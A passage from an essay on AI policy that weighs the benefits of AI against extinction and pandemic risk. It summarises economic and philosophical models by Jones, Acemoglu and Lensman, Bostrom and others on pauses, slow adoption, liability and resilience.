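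- A disaster could itself destroy some of AI's benefits. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford quoted by The Irish Times, fears that one serious mistake would cost science and medicine public trust that took years to recover.

The calculation also assumes that the restriction prevents a disaster. If the restriction delays both the benefits and the disaster by two years, two million lives are lost for little more than a postponement. To justify that loss, a temporary limit has to leave protections in place when it ends, such as working DNA screening.

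### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have made this comparison more carefully. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, and the 10 percent gain is worth it. With a 2 percent risk, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, and people should not use the AI at all.

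As people grow richer, they value life more highly relative to their income. In the 1 percent case, they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon this happens depends on how fast extra money loses its value, which economists call γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

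The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If γ is 2 and life today scores 6, infinite wealth would raise the score only to 7, so hardly anyone would risk much for it.

Jones then considers a single decision to adopt AI, with all the risk at the start. He also allows AI to halve the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. The table gives the largest extinction risk that would be worth taking.

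| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer life raises the risk worth accepting much more than wealth does. As a rough calculation, if the death rate is 1 percent a year and people value each future year 1 percent less than the one before, a person's remaining life counts as 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that to about 67. Anyone offered 67 years in place of 50 should accept up to a 25 percent risk of dying, even with no extra money.

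The acceptable risk from frontier models depends on which benefits require them. If specialized AI could halve the death rate without them, frontier models would mainly add income, and the acceptable risk would fall from 29 percent to closer to 5 percent. Limiting frontier models would be much harder to justify if only they could halve the death rate.

Jones admits that he made up the yearly risks, and his results are more useful for comparing assumptions than for setting policy. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people would consider extinction much worse. In his model, society either uses AI or does not, so the model cannot show whether a partial limit is better than a ban. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting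 an error in the code in August 2025, he found that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions.

A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), takes the development of AI for granted. It assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over about a decade and that spending could halve that risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the annual US GDP per person of $85,000. In most of the cases the paper considers, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, which Stanford GSB (2026) puts at more than $310 billion, even if the welfare of future generations is ignored. The exceptions are cases where the risk is low and the spending does little to reduce it. The same reasoning could justify a limit on AI that cost 1 percent of GDP, provided it reduced the risk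 as much as the spending would.

### Adopting a risky technology slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, come closer to the case for a limit. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some industries that have switched will then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether this disaster will happen, but it becomes less likely with each year that passes without it.

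In the paper's main example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20 percent. If it is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of danger falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The harm in each industry is between one and five times its output, and half of the industries cannot switch back to the old technology. The best plan is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 percent.

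In this model, a better technology should take longer to adopt. The harm grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. The result reverses when the possible harm is small compared with what an industry produces.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. A tax could correct this if governments could set a different rate for each industry. If they can't, barring the technology from the most dangerous industries until it has proved safer can still be better than no regulation. This gives some support to limits on particular uses.

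Acemoglu and Lensman's model produces long delays partly because it assumes the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so society loses little by waiting. Their formula implies that no industry should adopt the slower-improving version for about 18 years. That advice is hard to accept for AI, which is already useful. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They note that small experiments might speed up learning, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

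The model is also a poor guide to the risk of terrorism, because it concerns how widely industries use AI. Keeping AI out of schools or factories for 40 years would not stop a terrorist who had access to one capable AI model.

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many situations, rules applied after harm occurs, especially legal liability, work better than restrictions imposed in advance. Liability lets useful products reach people while encouraging companies to be careful. It is less suited to the disasters in P1, because no company could pay the damages for an epidemic that killed a million people.

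### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Bostrom, who proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, makes a forceful case against delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging.

He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would therefore increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 42 years. If the gain were only 20 years, the acceptable risk would drop to 33 percent.

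The choice is less extreme when waiting makes AI safer. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, each year of delay adds about a 2.5 percent chance that they die before the benefits arrive. If the risk of launching is 20 percent, another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by at least about 2 points. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow.

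He expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have a very capable system to study. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is therefore to develop such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. This supports a well-timed limit but not a ban lasting decades. He adds that a badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by exempting the military, creating a powerful surveillance system or becoming permanent by default.

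Medical progress without superintelligence would weaken the case for haste. Bostrom gives the example of cutting age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. But if specialized AI could bring it about sooner, a limit that exempted medical AI would also leave more time for everything else.

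The calculation considers only people alive today. In a preface to an online version, Bostrom says that deciding which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this choice leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes, and expects most would be appalled by an offer to live to 1,000 in return for even a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030.

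Häggström thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Supporters of moving quickly could reply that patients who would die during a long ban have not consented to it either. But the two cases are not equal, because a launch imposes a new risk on everybody at once, while a delay leaves people facing the risks they already have.

Bostrom's main concern is a superintelligence that turns on humanity, so his paper discusses misuse less. It shows that we could lose a huge amount from a long delay if the forecasts are right. A rule that only approved scientists may use AI for advanced virology would hardly delay superintelligence, so his argument gives little reason to oppose it.

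### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the assumption that AI will soon become superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet and expect it to change the economy over decades, because people and organizations adopt new tools slowly. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that try to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands. They argue that these policies become harder to enforce as models get cheaper to build, and concentrate AI in a few companies, where a single leak or mistake could defeat the whole system.

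Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better able to withstand misuse, an approach they call resilience. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into revealing a password. A model cannot detect whether a request for a persuasive email comes from a criminal or a shop. An email filter can examine the sender and the link, so it is better placed to stop the attack. By the same reasoning, screening DNA orders is better than trying to make a chatbot recognize every bad intention.

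This is a good argument against relying on limits alone, and much of what they recommend would help even if AI progress stopped. It is a weaker argument against having any limits, since governments can combine limits with safeguards.

Resilience is also less reassuring for pandemics than for phishing, because one failure can kill many people before defenses improve. In 2020, the first Western approval of a fully tested coronavirus vaccine came about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. By then, the official death toll was about 1.5 million. An engineered virus might spread faster or kill a larger share of those it infected.

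The disagreement about speed is harder to settle. Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people already adopt AI quickly without waiting for their employers or institutions. Later that year, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their critics agreed in a joint article that very advanced general AI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it in the near future, though they still disagreed about how likely that was.

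If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, there should be time to build defenses, and the case for slowing development is weak. But a short delay would also sacrifice fewer benefits, because most organizations would still be learning to use the models they already had. If AI spreads faster, as their critics expect, a delay would sacrifice more benefits, but defenders would also have a greater need for the extra time.
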